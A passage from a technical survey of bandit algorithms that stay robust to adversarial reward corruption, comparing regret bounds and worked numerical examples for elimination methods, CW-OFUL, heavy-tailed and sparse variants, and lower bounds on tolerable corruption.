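on either side of the average. An arm whose expected reward is Δ below the best arm's then survives for at most about $\log(KT/\delta)/\Delta^2 + C/\Delta$ trials. Each trial loses Δ, so the corruption adds about C per arm, or KC in total.

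The same idea worked badly for OFUL because an ellipsoid has a single radius, which must be large enough to cover the case where all the corruption fell where there is least data. With coordinate vectors as arms, adding C to the radius increases the bonus of an arm tried n times by about $C/\sqrt n$ instead of C/n. For C = 100 and n = 10,000, the bonus grows by about 1 instead of 0.01.

The repaired algorithm loses about KC even when nobody attacks. To avoid this, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of arm elimination, one fast and one slow. In each round, the algorithm uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast one otherwise. The slow copy receives one unit of corruption on average, so slightly wider confidence intervals are enough to protect it. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too.

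When the total corruption C is unknown, the algorithm runs about $\log_2 T$ copies, or layers, and chooses layer ℓ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. If C = 100, layer 7 runs in one round out of 128 on average and receives about 0.8 units of corruption on average. Meanwhile, the faster, lower-numbered layers, which the algorithm uses in most rounds, may have dropped the best arm. Layer 7 eventually drops the inferior arms, and its decisions override those of all the faster layers.

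Layer 7 takes 128 times as many rounds to collect its evidence as an algorithm that runs all the time. C therefore multiplies the clean regret, and the bound is of order

$$KC\sum_i \frac{1}{\Delta_i},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\Delta_i$ is arm i's gap to the best arm. In the hardest case, when the gaps are about $\sqrt{K/T}$, this becomes $K^{1.5}C\sqrt T$. With ten arms and a million rounds, each unit of corruption adds about 32,000 to the bound.

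Random layers protect only against a weak adversary, who may know the probability of each layer but not which one is drawn. A strong adversary could wait for the rounds in which a slow layer runs and use the whole budget in those rounds.

### Giving bad arms another chance

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, remove the multiplication by never dropping an arm for good. Their algorithm is called BARBAR, for "Bad Arms get Recourse". It works in phases and estimates each arm's gap from the preceding phase alone. In phase m, it plans

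$$n_i = \frac{\lambda}{\hat\Delta_i^2}$$

trials of arm i, where $\hat\Delta_i$ is the estimated gap and λ is a constant that grows slowly with K and log T. The estimates start at 1, and the lowest value the algorithm allows halves with every phase, so promising arms get up to four times as many trials as before. An arm with a large estimated gap still gets a few. The algorithm draws the arm for each round at random, in proportion to the planned numbers.

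The random draw limits how far false rewards can move the average of an arm that the algorithm rarely tries. If a phase has N rounds, only a share $n_i/N$ of the corruption prepared for arm i reaches the algorithm on average, and the algorithm averages it over about $n_i$ trials. The arm's average therefore moves by about C/N, however small $n_i$ is. A strong adversary could wait until the algorithm draws the arm and move its average by $C/n_i$, so this guarantee also holds only against weak adversaries.

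False rewards in one phase distort the next phase's plan, but their influence on the gap estimates falls by a factor of eight with every further phase. The minimum length of a phase grows only by a factor of four, so the later losses form a shrinking series. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

$$KC+\sum_i\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}\log\!\left(\frac{K\log T}{\delta}\right).$$

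With ten arms and a million rounds, the clean term of the regret in the hardest case is about 3,200, ignoring logarithmic factors, and each unit of corruption adds 10. An attacker would need a corruption level of about 316 to double the regret.

BARBAR's regret can actually grow by the factor K. Suppose one arm always earns 1 and the others earn 0. An attacker sets the good arm's reward to zero throughout one phase of about C rounds. All arms then look equal, so in the next phase BARBAR tries each of them about C times, which adds about (K − 1)C to its regret. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether another algorithm can avoid this factor without extra information.

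They do remove it in some special cases. If all the corruption falls in the first C rounds, restarting ordinary arm elimination from scratch every time the number of rounds doubles is enough. The attack by Xu and colleagues that overwrites only the opening rounds would fail against this schedule.

BARBAR's constants are far too large for direct use. With ten arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, λ is about 10,600, so the first phase samples all arms equally for about 106,000 rounds.

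### A first version for linear bandits

Gupta and colleagues list linear bandits as an open problem, and Li, Lou and Shan studied it later the same year. They assume a weak adversary and a fixed set of arms that forms a polytope, a solid with flat faces, in d dimensions. In linear problems the algorithm doesn't have to try every arm, because the rewards in d well-chosen directions determine the rewards of all the arms. Li, Lou and Shan fit a large ellipsoid inside the polytope and use its d axes as these directions. Every arm is then a combination of the axes with coefficients of at most 2d.

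In each round, the algorithm either tries a random axis or plays the arm that looked best in the preceding phase. It estimates the parameter only from the trials of the axes, one axis at a time. This keeps the estimate independent of the algorithm's own preferences, but the arms it plays for reward teach it nothing. With Δ as the gap between the best and second-best corners of the polytope, the regret is of order

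$$\frac{d^2C\log T}{\Delta}+\frac{d^5\log(d\log T/\delta)\log T}{\Delta^2}.$$

Corruption adds a separate term to the regret bound, but the regret without corruption is much worse than OFUL's. With ten features, the constants in the proof make the first phase longer than eight billion rounds. The result shows that an additive guarantee is possible for linear bandits, but it doesn't provide a usable algorithm.

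### Robust Phased Elimination

Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, obtain a better bound against a stronger opponent. Their attacker knows the true parameter, and sees the chosen arm and the noise before changing the reward. The algorithm, Robust Phased Elimination, is the one that Wang and colleagues later attacked. It has a fixed set of k arms with feature vectors no longer than 1, and each phase goes as follows:

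1. The algorithm computes a near-optimal design, which is a set of weights ζ(a) on the remaining arms. If it tries arms in proportion to these weights, no remaining arm's reward is very uncertain. Formally, $\|a\|^2_{\Gamma^{-1}}\le 2d$ for every remaining arm, with $\Gamma=\sum_a\zeta(a)\,aa^\top$. At most $m_0=4d(\log\log d+18)$ arms have positive weight.
2. It tries each arm with positive weight $m\max\{\zeta(a),1/m_0\}$ times, rounded up. The minimum prevents the attacker from concentrating on an arm with very few trials.
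3. It estimates the parameter by least squares from this phase's rewards alone.
4. It drops every arm whose estimated reward is below the highest by more than
$$2\sqrt{\frac{4d}{m}\log\frac1\delta}+\frac{2\hat C\,m_0\sqrt{8d}}{m},$$
where $\hat C$ is the corruption it allows for.
5. It doubles m and starts the next phase.

Bogunovic and colleagues' estimator is algebraically identical to ordinary least squares on the same data, although they describe it as more robust than the usual estimator because it first averages the rewards of each arm. The protection comes from the minimum number of trials, the fresh start in every phase and the wider threshold.

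The allowance for corruption in the threshold shrinks like 1/m, so C gets a term of its own in the bound. If C is known and $\hat C = C$, corruption can keep an arm in play only if its true reward is within about $d^{3/2}C/m$ of the best. The next phase lasts a few times m rounds, so it loses about $d^{3/2}C$ to such arms, whatever its length. There are at most $\log_2 T$ phases, and the total regret is of order

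$$\sqrt{dT\log(k/\delta)}+d^{3/2}C\log T.$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, with ten features and a million rounds, each unit of corruption adds about 32 to this bound, compared with 3,200 for OFUL with a simple widened ellipsoid. The constants in the proof are again large. When they are included, one unit of corruption adds more than four million, which is more than the number of rounds.

When C is unknown, the algorithm starts with a generous allowance and later halves it from phase to phase. Once the allowance falls below the true C, an attacker can get the best arm dropped. By then the phases are long, so C can shift the estimates only slightly, and an arm nearly as good as the best survives. The loss from this arm over the remaining rounds is of order C², and the regret becomes

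$$\sqrt{dT\log(k/\delta)}+d^{3/2}C\log T+C^2.$$

Over a million rounds, the last term of the bound adds 10,000 when the corruption level C is 100, and a million, equal to the number of rounds, when C is 1,000. The guarantee is therefore useful only when C is well below √T. The theorem also requires C to be at most $\sqrt T/(m_0\log T)$, which is less than 0.1 for ten features and a million rounds. A version of the theorem that allows any C multiplies the last term by $d^2(\log T)^2$.

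Wang and colleagues say that LinUCB also tolerates corruption of up to √T, but with a larger extra loss, of order C√T. This can hold in general only if LinUCB has a wider bonus than usual, since Garcelon and colleagues defeat the ordinary version with changes of order $(\log T)^2$.

Bogunovic and colleagues tested Robust Phased Elimination, with smaller constants, on 50 arms with five features, over 40,000 rounds with C = 150. They started the attack on it when its allowance first fell below C. On average over ten runs, it ended with about the same regret as LinUCB and Thompson sampling. But in the worst two runs, its regret levelled off, while the regret of LinUCB and Thompson sampling kept rising linearly.

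### Why elimination doesn't repair OFUL

Elimination doesn't work when the set of arms changes every round, as OFUL allows. Zhao and colleagues give this as the reason most earlier robust methods don't carry over to contextual bandits. On a news site, the vector that describes a reader and an article together may occur only once, so the algorithm can't plan 500 trials of it, and dropping it afterwards has no effect. Dropping the article itself would be a mistake, because an article that bores one reader may be the best choice for the next. Li, Lou and Shan also note that the gap between the best arms is hard to estimate when the arms keep changing.

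An infinite number of arms is a smaller obstacle, because if the set is fixed, the algorithm can work with a fine grid of arms. The logarithm of the grid's size is roughly proportional to $d$, which raises the clean regret from order $\sqrt{dT}$ to order $d\sqrt T$, the same as OFUL's.

Zhao and colleagues apply the layered approach of Lykouris and colleagues to OFUL, keeping a separate confidence region for each layer instead of a list of surviving arms. This works for changing contexts and unknown C, but the regret is of order $C^2d\sqrt T$ when the noise is equally strong everywhere. It is sublinear only while C stays below $T^{1/4}$, which is about 32 for a million rounds. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption and Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Tani and Futami, 2026) compares additive bounds for changing contexts. These bounds come from methods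 that reduce the influence of suspect observations, not from elimination.

### Contexts that vary enough

Bogunovic and colleagues also prove an additive guarantee for changing contexts, but only if the contexts contain enough random variation. The algorithm estimates the shared parameter by least squares and always chooses the arm with the highest estimated reward, without any exploration bonus or allowance for C.

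Each arm's context in a round is an arbitrary vector plus a random perturbation. The perturbations have to be diverse, which means that even the contexts the algorithm selects vary in every direction by at least some amount $\lambda_0>0$. More precisely, $\lambda_0$ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of the expected matrix $aa^\top$ for a selected context a. After t rounds, the data contain at least about $\lambda_0t/16$ units of information in every direction. False rewards can then move the estimate by no more than $16C/(\lambda_0t)$. Adding this up over all rounds gives a regret of order

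$$\frac1{\lambda_0}\left(\sqrt{dT\log(dT/\delta)}+C\log T\right),$$

even against a strong adversary.

When contexts are diverse, the reward from any arm also gives information about the others, so true rewards gradually outweigh the false ones even for an arm the algorithm avoids. This can't happen in the separate-parameter model, because an arm's long vector has zeros in the places that belong to the other arms, so $\lambda_0$ is zero however varied the readers are.

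The factor $1/\lambda_0$ can also be very large in the shared-parameter model. The proof requires normally distributed perturbations to be small, which makes the factor at least of order $d(\log T)^2$. For ten features and a million rounds, $d(\log T)^2$ is about 1,900, so the bound exceeds the horizon unless the constants are very small.

The simulation results look better than the theorem's guarantee. With 25 arms, 5,000 rounds and C = 50, one attack reversed the sign of the expected rewards until its budget ran out. Regret was still rising linearly at the end without perturbations, but had almost levelled off with large ones. LinUCB and Thompson sampling also seemed to benefit from varied contexts. In a MovieLens test where the algorithms chose among 30 randomly drawn films in each round, all three recovered from attacks with C = 150 within 20,000 rounds. No theorem covers LinUCB here,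 and Bogunovic and colleagues note that a stronger attack might still cause regret proportional to T.

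## Defences that give uncertain observations less weight

OFUL's arms can change in every round, so an algorithm that repairs it can't plan repeated trials of the same arm, as the elimination methods do. It can still decide how much each reward should count. Ordinary ridge regression counts all records equally. Weighted ridge regression gives the record of round s a weight $w_s \ge 0$ and minimises

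$$\lambda\|\theta\|^2+\sum_{s=1}^{t} w_s\big(Y_s-\langle X_s,\theta\rangle\big)^2 .$$

The solution looks like OFUL's estimate with the weights inserted:

$$\hat\theta_t = V_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t} w_sX_sY_s,\qquad V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s=1}^{t} w_sX_sX_s^\top .$$

A record with weight 0.1 adds a tenth as much to the matrix V as one with full weight. Whether this helps against an attacker depends on which records get the low weights.

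### Weights based on noise

Zhao and colleagues give noisier records less weight, a standard way to make estimates more precise. In each round, their learner receives an upper bound $\sigma_t$ on the standard deviation of the noise. It weights the record by $1/\bar\sigma_t^2$, where $\bar\sigma_t$ is the larger of $\sigma_t$ and $(R+1)/\sqrt d$, and R is the greatest possible size of the noise. The lower limit on $\bar\sigma_t$ keeps every weight at or below $d/(R+1)^2$. Without it, a single false reward in a round with almost no noise could dominate the estimate.

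Their algorithm for unknown C, multi-level weighted OFUL, picks a level at random in each round, as the layered algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues does. The confidence region of level ℓ is the overlap of two ellipsoids. One surrounds the estimate from all the data, and its radius includes an allowance of $2^\ell\sqrt d$ for corruption. The other surrounds the estimate from the rounds that used this level, and its allowance has a logarithmic factor in place of $2^\ell$. If the ellipsoids don't overlap, the algorithm uses the next level's region.

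With C = 500, level 9 is the first with a large enough allowance, since $2^9 = 512$. The algorithm uses it about once in 512 rounds, so only about one unit of corruption reaches its data, and its region contains the true parameter with high probability. The regions of the lower levels may not, and the algorithm uses those levels in nearly all rounds. The proof limits the loss in these rounds by comparing the chosen arm with the one the algorithm would have chosen at level 9. But the algorithm rarely plays that arm, so the uncertainty about it shrinks slowly, which multiplies the regret bound by about C. The wider radius multiplies the bound by C again.

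When the noise is equally strong throughout, the resulting bound is of order $C^2d\sqrt T$. With ten features and a million rounds, it reaches the number of rounds at C = 10. When there is very little noise, $C^2$ multiplies only $\sqrt{dT}$, and the bound reaches the number of rounds at about C = 18.

Multi-level weighted OFUL did better in simulations than its bound suggests. Zhao and colleagues used 20 features and 20 arms, and the attacker reversed the sign of the expected rewards in the first k rounds. The set of arms then stayed fixed, so an algorithm that had learned the reversed parameter might keep choosing the same bad arm. At corruption levels they put at 180 to 900, multi-level weighted OFUL had much lower regret than OFUL and only slightly higher regret than a version given the corruption level C. On clean data, it had higher regret than OFUL.

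The attacks were weaker than stated. Zhao and colleagues set C = 2k, but the largest expected reward among their 20 arms is typically only about 0.28. By their definition, each round of reversed rewards adds about 0.37 to C, so the true levels were roughly a fifth of the stated ones.

A more basic weakness of noise-based weights is that they ignore how much information the algorithm already has about an arm. A false reward does the most damage on an arm unlike any the algorithm has tried, but it still gets the highest possible weight if that arm's rewards have little noise.

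### Weights based on uncertainty

He and colleagues base the weight on the uncertainty of the chosen arm instead. Their algorithm, confidence-weighted OFUL or CW-OFUL, sets

$$w_t=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\alpha}{\|X_t\|_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}}\right\},$$

where α > 0 is a threshold. If the uncertainty is at most α, the record gets full weight. If it is ten times α, the record gets a weight of one tenth. The algorithm then chooses arms as OFUL does. With a very large α, every weight is 1 and the algorithm is OFUL.

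The weights in CW-OFUL don't depend on the rewards, so the algorithm doesn't screen for false ones. Making changes to the rewards small enough to look natural therefore doesn't help an attacker.

In the earlier example with two features and λ = 1, the algorithm has chosen the arm (1, 0) 99 times and (0, 1) once. Adding 1 to the only reward for (0, 1) raises OFUL's estimate for that arm by 0.5. In CW-OFUL with α = 0.1, that observation has a weight of 0.1, so the estimate rises by 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. The first reward for (1, 0) also had a weight of 0.1, but later rewards for that arm had larger weights, reaching about 0.6 by the 99th.

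### The effect on the confidence radius

If the attacker adds $c_s$ to the reward of round s, the weighted estimate contains an extra error of $V_t^{-1}\sum_s w_sX_sc_s$. In the norm that defines the ellipsoid, its size is

$$\left\|\sum_{s=1}^t w_sX_sc_s\right\|_{V_t^{-1}}\le\sum_{s=1}^t|c_s|\,w_s\|X_s\|_{V_t^{-1}}\le\sum_{s=1}^t|c_s|\,w_s\|X_s\|_{V_{s-1}^{-1}}\le\alpha C .$$

The first inequality is the triangle inequality. The second holds because later records can only reduce the uncertainty about $X_s$. The third follows from the definition of the weights, since each weight multiplied by its uncertainty is the smaller of that uncertainty and α.

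A unit of corruption therefore accounts for at most α of the confidence radius, whichever rewards the attacker falsifies. In OFUL it can account for as much as $L/\sqrt\lambda$, where L is the length of the longest feature vector. The attacker reaches this maximum by falsifying the rewards of unfamiliar arms.

The weights don't interfere with OFUL's treatment of ordinary noise. The proof replaces $X_s$ by $\sqrt{w_s}X_s$ and $\eta_s$ by $\sqrt{w_s}\eta_s$. Neither is larger than before, and the algorithm knows the weight before it sees the reward, so the original inequality still applies. With the radius

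$$\beta=\sigma\sqrt{d\log\frac{1+TL^2/\lambda}{\delta}}+\sqrt\lambda\,S+\alpha C,$$

the ellipsoid contains the true parameter in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. The result holds even against a strong adversary.

### Adding up the regret

A small α keeps the radius small, but it also slows learning, because records with low weights add little to V. The proof has to show that slower learning doesn't add too much loss. Let $u_t=\|X_t\|_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}$ be the uncertainty of the arm chosen in round t. As in OFUL, the loss in that round is at most $2\beta u_t$, so the next step is to add up the uncertainties.

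OFUL's usual analysis applies to the rounds with full weight. The matrix V contains all the earlier full-weight records, so the uncertainties in these rounds add up to order $\sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

In rounds with reduced weight, $w_t=\alpha/u_t$, which gives

$$u_t=\frac{w_tu_t^2}{\alpha}.$$

The numerator is the squared uncertainty of the rescaled vector $\sqrt{w_t}X_t$. By OFUL's argument, these squares, each capped at 1, add up to at most $2d\log(1+TL^2/\lambda)$. The uncertainties in the reduced-weight rounds therefore add up to order $d/\alpha$, up to a factor logarithmic in the horizon. He and colleagues point out that a cruder proof, which replaces every weight with the smallest possible one, would give order $\sqrt{dT}/\alpha$.

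The radius is of order $\sqrt d+\alpha C$ for constant σ, λ and S. Multiplying it by the two sums gives

$$(\sqrt d+\alpha C)\left(\sqrt{dT}+\frac d\alpha\right)=d\sqrt T+\alpha C\sqrt{dT}+\frac{d^{3/2}}{\alpha}+dC .$$

With $\alpha=\sqrt d/C$, the second term becomes $d\sqrt T$ and the third becomes $dC$, so the regret is of order

$$d\sqrt T+dC,$$

up to logarithmic factors. Lower bounds show that no algorithm can improve either term by more than such factors.

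### What the guarantee is worth

With ten features, a million rounds and a corruption level C of 500, the threshold α is about 0.006. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the clean term of the regret bound is 10,000 and the corruption term is 5,000. Adding C to OFUL's radius instead gives a regret bound of more than 1,500,000, which exceeds the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing.

Robust VOFUL, an earlier algorithm from *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also has a regret bound in which the terms in C and $\sqrt T$ are added rather than multiplied. It is impractical because it has to search an intersection of exponentially many sets.

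| Algorithm | Order of the regret | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| OFUL with C added to the radius | $d\sqrt T+C\sqrt{dT}$ | 1,590,000 |
| OFUL with $\sqrt C$ added to the radius | $d\sqrt T+\sqrt{dCT}$ | 81,000 |
| Multi-level weighted OFUL | $C^2d\sqrt T$ | 2,500,000,000 |
| Robust VOFUL | $d^{4.5}\sqrt T+d^4C$ | 37,000,000 |
| Robust Phased Elimination, known C | $\sqrt{dT}+d^{3/2}C$ | 19,000 |
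| CW-OFUL | $d\sqrt T+dC$ | 15,000 |

Adding only $\sqrt C$ to the radius is enough when no single change exceeds 1. This holds in a click-based system, so 81,000 is the fairer figure for a widened ellipsoid there. Robust Phased Elimination comes close to CW-OFUL but needs a fixed set of arms. The values for multi-level weighted OFUL and Robust VOFUL are based on a different definition of C, which adds up the largest change prepared for any arm in each round.

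The constants matter as much here as for the elimination methods. With σ = S = L = λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the full bound in the proof of He and colleagues is about 1.8 million for the same example. Expected rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the greatest possible loss is two million and the bound is almost uninformative. At a hundred million rounds, the bound is about 5% of the greatest possible loss. With the same constants, adding C to OFUL's radius gives a bound of about 17 million at a million rounds, so CW-OFUL's bound is still much smaller.

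A direct calculation shows that the algorithm itself improves, not only the bound. In the earlier one-dimensional example, an attacker reverses the first 100 rewards, and all later rewards are true but come from the short arms −0.01 and 0.01. OFUL loses about 20,000, however wide its ellipsoid is.

The 100 reversals each change a reward by 2, so C = 200, and CW-OFUL sets α = 1/200. The first false reward has a weight of 0.005, and all 100 together have the weight of 0.56 of a full record. The later records from short arms have weights of about 0.6 to 0.7. The estimate becomes positive after about 8,300 of these rounds, and the total loss is about 370. The two arms always have the same exploration bonus, so the improvement comes entirely from the estimate.

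The proof also applies to fabricated records, although He and colleagues consider only changed rewards. A fabricated record acts like a trial whose reward differs from its arm's expected reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, n such records add at most n to C. They may also shrink the uncertainty about some arms, but this doesn't weaken the bound, because each unit of corruption still accounts for at most α of the radius. The same argument covers fabricated records in a log used for a warm start, if the algorithm also applies the weights to the log.

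In the separate-parameter model, d is the total number of coefficients across all arms. Ten articles with ten features each give d = 100, which makes both terms of the bound ten times as large as with d = 10.

### When nobody knows C

A site can't usually measure C, because it would have to know the genuine rewards. He and colleagues replace C with an assumed level $\bar C$, set $\alpha=\sqrt d/\bar C$, and use a fixed radius. If the true C is no larger than $\bar C$, the regret is of order

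$$d\sqrt T+d\bar C .$$

They suggest $\bar C=\sqrt T$, which makes the two terms equal. The algorithm then has regret of order $d\sqrt T$, the same order as OFUL on clean data, for every corruption level up to $\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, this covers a total change of up to 1,000 to the rewards. The guarantee of Robust Phased Elimination for unknown C is useful only well below that level.

If C exceeds the assumed level, the theorem gives only the trivial bound, which is proportional to T. The corruption can then move the estimate by more than the radius allows, so the ellipsoid may no longer contain the true parameter. However, the radius in the theorem is wider than necessary, so with ten features, a million rounds and the constants used above, the proof still works up to about $3.4\bar C$. Beyond that, an attacker may be able to cause linear regret.

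Raising $\bar C$ extends the protection but weakens the guarantee for everyone. With $\bar C=T^{3/4}$, about 32,000 for a million rounds, the second term becomes 320,000. Some other methods adapt to the unknown corruption level instead of assuming one, but they have their own drawbacks and conditions.

Modelling errors also use up the corruption allowance. If true expected rewards differ from the best linear model by up to ε in each round, the algorithm can't distinguish this error from corruption, and C may be as large as Tε. With an error of 0.001 per round, a million rounds produce C = 1,000, which uses all of $\bar C=\sqrt T$ before any attack. He and colleagues note that CW-OFUL's regret from such errors, of order $dT\varepsilon$, is larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$ than that of the best algorithms designed to handle them.

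### The price in clean data

The weights also reduce the influence of genuine rewards. Suppose the arms are ten coordinate vectors, σ = λ = 1, and a site uses $\bar C$ = 1,000 for a million rounds. The threshold α is then about 0.003. After n trials of an arm, as long as its records have reduced weight, the arm's entry in V is about

$$\left(1+\frac{\alpha n}{2}\right)^2 .$$

A thousand trials therefore count for less than six full ones, and the records reach full weight only after about 200,000 trials.

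Suppose an arm is 0.1 worse than the best. Ignoring logarithms, OFUL has a radius of about $\sqrt d$, or 3.2, and stops trying the arm when the arm's bonus falls to 0.1, after about 1,000 trials and a loss of 100. CW-OFUL has a radius of about 6.3, because it includes the allowance for corruption, and takes nearly 40,000 trials, which lose almost 4,000. For an arm that is 0.5 worse, OFUL loses only about 20, while CW-OFUL still loses about 3,700. CW-OFUL loses roughly $4\bar C$ per inferior arm whatever the gap, because it has to allow for the possibility that most of the evidence is false.

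A second theorem by He and colleagues, for problems in which every inferior arm is worse than the best by at least Δ, supports the same conclusion. CW-OFUL's regret is of order $d^2/\Delta+dC$, where C is the corruption level for which the algorithm is set. With ten features and Δ = 0.1, the first term is 1,000, but setting the algorithm for a level of 1,000 adds 10,000. Protection against $\sqrt T$ corruption does not raise the worst-case order of regret on clean data, $d\sqrt T$, but it can add substantial regret in an easy problem, where OFUL does far better than its worst case.

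### Heavy-tailed noise

CW-OFUL assumes that large random deviations are very rare, but some rewards, such as financial returns, may have infinite variance. In March 2026, Tani and Futami presented CR-Hvt-UCB, which handles such noise and corruption together. It requires only that the noise $\eta_t$ has a finite average value of $|\eta_t|^{1+\epsilon}$ for some known $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. When $\epsilon = 1$, this means that the noise has finite variance.

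The algorithm replaces the squared error with the Huber loss. For an error z and a threshold τ, this loss is

$$f_\tau(z)=\begin{cases} z^2/2 & \text{if } |z|\le\tau,\\ \tau|z|-\tau^2/2 & \text{if } |z|>\tau.\end{cases}$$

Beyond the threshold, the loss grows in a straight line, so one extreme reward can pull the estimate only with a limited force. Before applying the loss, the algorithm divides the error by a scale $\sigma_t$, which is the largest of several quantities. One of them is

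$$\sqrt C\,\kappa^{-1/4}\sqrt{u_t},$$

where $u_t$ is again the uncertainty of the chosen arm and κ is of order d, apart from logarithms. Dividing an error by $\sigma_t$ and then squaring it is the same as giving the squared error a weight of $1/\sigma_t^2$. When this quantity is the largest, the weight is $\sqrt\kappa/(Cu_t)$, which is essentially CW-OFUL's weight with $\alpha=\sqrt d/C$.

In a system that learns from clicks, protection has to come mainly from the weight, which depends on how unfamiliar the arm is. The Huber loss depends on the size of the reward, and a false click gives the same reward as a real one.

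GAdaOFUL (2025), an earlier algorithm by Yu and colleagues, combines similar ideas. It also covers generalized linear bandits, in which expected rewards follow a fixed curve of a linear score, but it requires finite variance. It refits its estimate to all past records in every round, so each update takes longer than the last. CR-Hvt-UCB uses each new reward to make a single correction, called a mirror descent step, to the current estimate and then discards the reward. Its work per round therefore depends on d but not on the number of past rounds.

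If the noise has the same limit in every round, the regret is of order

$$dT^{\frac{1}{1+\epsilon}}+dT^{\frac{1-\epsilon}{2(1+\epsilon)}}\max\{1,C\}.$$

When ε = 1, this bound matches CW-OFUL's. Heavier tails (smaller ε) increase both terms. With ten features and a million rounds, lowering ε from 1 to 0.4 raises the clean term from 10,000 to about 193,000, and the amount added by each unit of corruption from 10 to about 193.

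Tani and Futami ran simulations of 5,000 rounds, with ten features and 20 new random arms in each round. The attacker reversed the sign of the expected rewards until the changes added up to 100. With noise of finite variance, CR-Hvt-UCB had about the same regret as GAdaOFUL and ran several orders of magnitude faster. With noise of infinite variance, GAdaOFUL's regret grew almost linearly even without an attack, while CR-Hvt-UCB's grew sublinearly both with and without an attack.

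The theorem doesn't explain these results. With finite variance and the simulation's other settings, its formula gives a confidence radius of more than 30,000. The exploration bonus would then overwhelm the estimated rewards for all 5,000 rounds, so the regret curves suggest that the experiments used a much smaller radius. According to the paper's abstract, the algorithm needs no prior knowledge of the amount of corruption, C, but the corresponding theorem requires an upper limit on C, and the regret depends on that limit instead of the true amount.

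### Sparse parameters and limited resources

Many systems have thousands of features but only a few that matter, so a bound with d as a factor is of little use to them. They may also have to stay within budgets, for example for advertising or stock. Wang, Li and colleagues studied both problems together in *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (September 2026). Their algorithm, ROPD, works in the separate-parameter model. It estimates each arm's reward and its use of each resource with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero.

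ROPD doesn't reduce the weight of uncertain records. It widens the confidence bounds, as the simplest repair of OFUL does, but the widening costs much less. If an arm has n records with a total corruption of $C_n$, its predicted reward is wrong by at most

$$\frac{7\rho_n\sqrt s}{\kappa}+\frac{4C_n}{\kappa n}.$$

Here s is an upper limit on the number of features that matter, and $\rho_n$ falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The constant κ, which is unrelated to the κ of Tani and Futami, measures how well the contexts recorded for the arm distinguish between sparse parameters. The second term shrinks like 1/n, as in the elimination methods. This rate isn't guaranteed for OFUL, because its data may contain almost no information in some directions.

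The guarantee therefore depends on how the algorithm obtains varied records. One version chooses arms at random in some rounds and fits its estimates only to the records from those rounds. If Γ is a known upper limit on the corruption, its regret is of order $T^{2/3}+\Gamma T^{1/3}$. For a million rounds, that is 10,000 plus 100 for each unit of Γ, ignoring constants, logarithms and factors for the number of arms and relevant features. The other version learns from all its choices and has regret of order $\sqrt T+\Gamma$, or 1,000 plus 1 per unit. But its guarantee requires the records it collects under attack to be varied enough, and Wang, Li and colleagues stress that varied contexts in the population don't ensure this.

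An attacker can do more damage by falsifying resource use as well as rewards than by falsifying rewards alone. If the log repeatedly records an expensive advertisement as cheap, ROPD underestimates its cost and shows it more often. ROPD also overestimates the remaining budget, sets the internal price of the resource too low, and stops spending too late. The corruption level adds the change in reward to the change in resource use, with the latter converted into units of reward, and counts only the most corrupted arm in each round. The adversary must act before the algorithm makes its random choice.

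Before each choice, ROPD checks that every budget can still cover the largest possible expense. Recorded use therefore never exceeds the budget, and true use exceeds it by at most the total amount by which the attacker falsified the records. If an advertiser has a budget of 100,000 and an attacker hides expenses of 500, the overspend is at most 500. An advertiser who knows in advance that the attacker can hide at most 500 can hold back that amount to stay within the true budget, but then has less to spend. Unlike the regret bounds, these budget guarantees hold in every run and don't depend on the accuracy of the estimates.

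## How much corruption any algorithm can withstand

CW-OFUL keeps its regret at order $d\sqrt T$ as long as the corruption level stays below $\sqrt T$, but a larger attack can still defeat it. Liu and Shroff concluded that no good bandit algorithm can withstand an attacker who sees its choices. The argument behind most online attacks assumes little about the algorithm except low regret, which CW-OFUL also has. A sublinear amount of corruption can be anywhere from $\log T$ to just under $T$, and lower bounds on regret show where in that range an algorithm's tolerance ends.

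### Lower bounds when C is known

The simplest lower bound goes back to Lykouris and colleagues. Suppose there is one feature, the arms are 1 and −1, and the true coefficient is either 1 or −1. The adversary changes every reward to zero for the first C rounds, so the algorithm learns nothing about the coefficient in these rounds. Each wrong choice adds 2 to its regret, so its regret is at least C for at least one of the two coefficients.

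Bogunovic and colleagues prove a stronger bound, which grows with the number of features. For every d, there is a problem with d arms in which any algorithm, even one given C, has regret of order at least dC with probability at least 1/2. The arms are the coordinate vectors. One arm earns 1 and the others earn 0, and the adversary uses its budget to replace the good arm's reward with zero the first C times the algorithm chooses it. With ten arms and C = 500, at least five arms have had fewer than 500 trials after 2,500 rounds. These arms have returned only zeros, so any of them could be the good one, in which case the algorithm's regret already exceeds 2,000.

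The corruption term in CW-OFUL's regret matches this bound, up to logarithmic factors, when C is known.

### Two worlds that look the same

For an algorithm that doesn't know C, Bogunovic and colleagues prove a much harsher result for problems with two features and two arms. Suppose the algorithm guarantees regret of at most R on clean data with probability at least 1 − δ, where R ≤ T/16. Then there is a problem in which a corruption level of 2R makes its regret proportional to T with probability at least 1 − δ.

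The proof compares two environments in which article A gives a reward of 1/4 per showing. In the clean environment, article B gives 1/8, so each showing of B adds 1/8 to the regret, and the guarantee limits B to 8R showings. In the attacked environment, B's true reward is 3/8, which makes it the better article, but the adversary lowers the reward to 1/8 whenever the algorithm shows B. Each reduction uses 1/4 unit of the adversary's budget, so a budget of 2R covers 8R showings. Because the algorithm receives the same rewards as in the clean environment, it makes the same choices and shows B at most 8R times. It therefore shows A in at least T − 8R rounds, which is at least half of them, and each of these rounds adds 1/8 to the regret.

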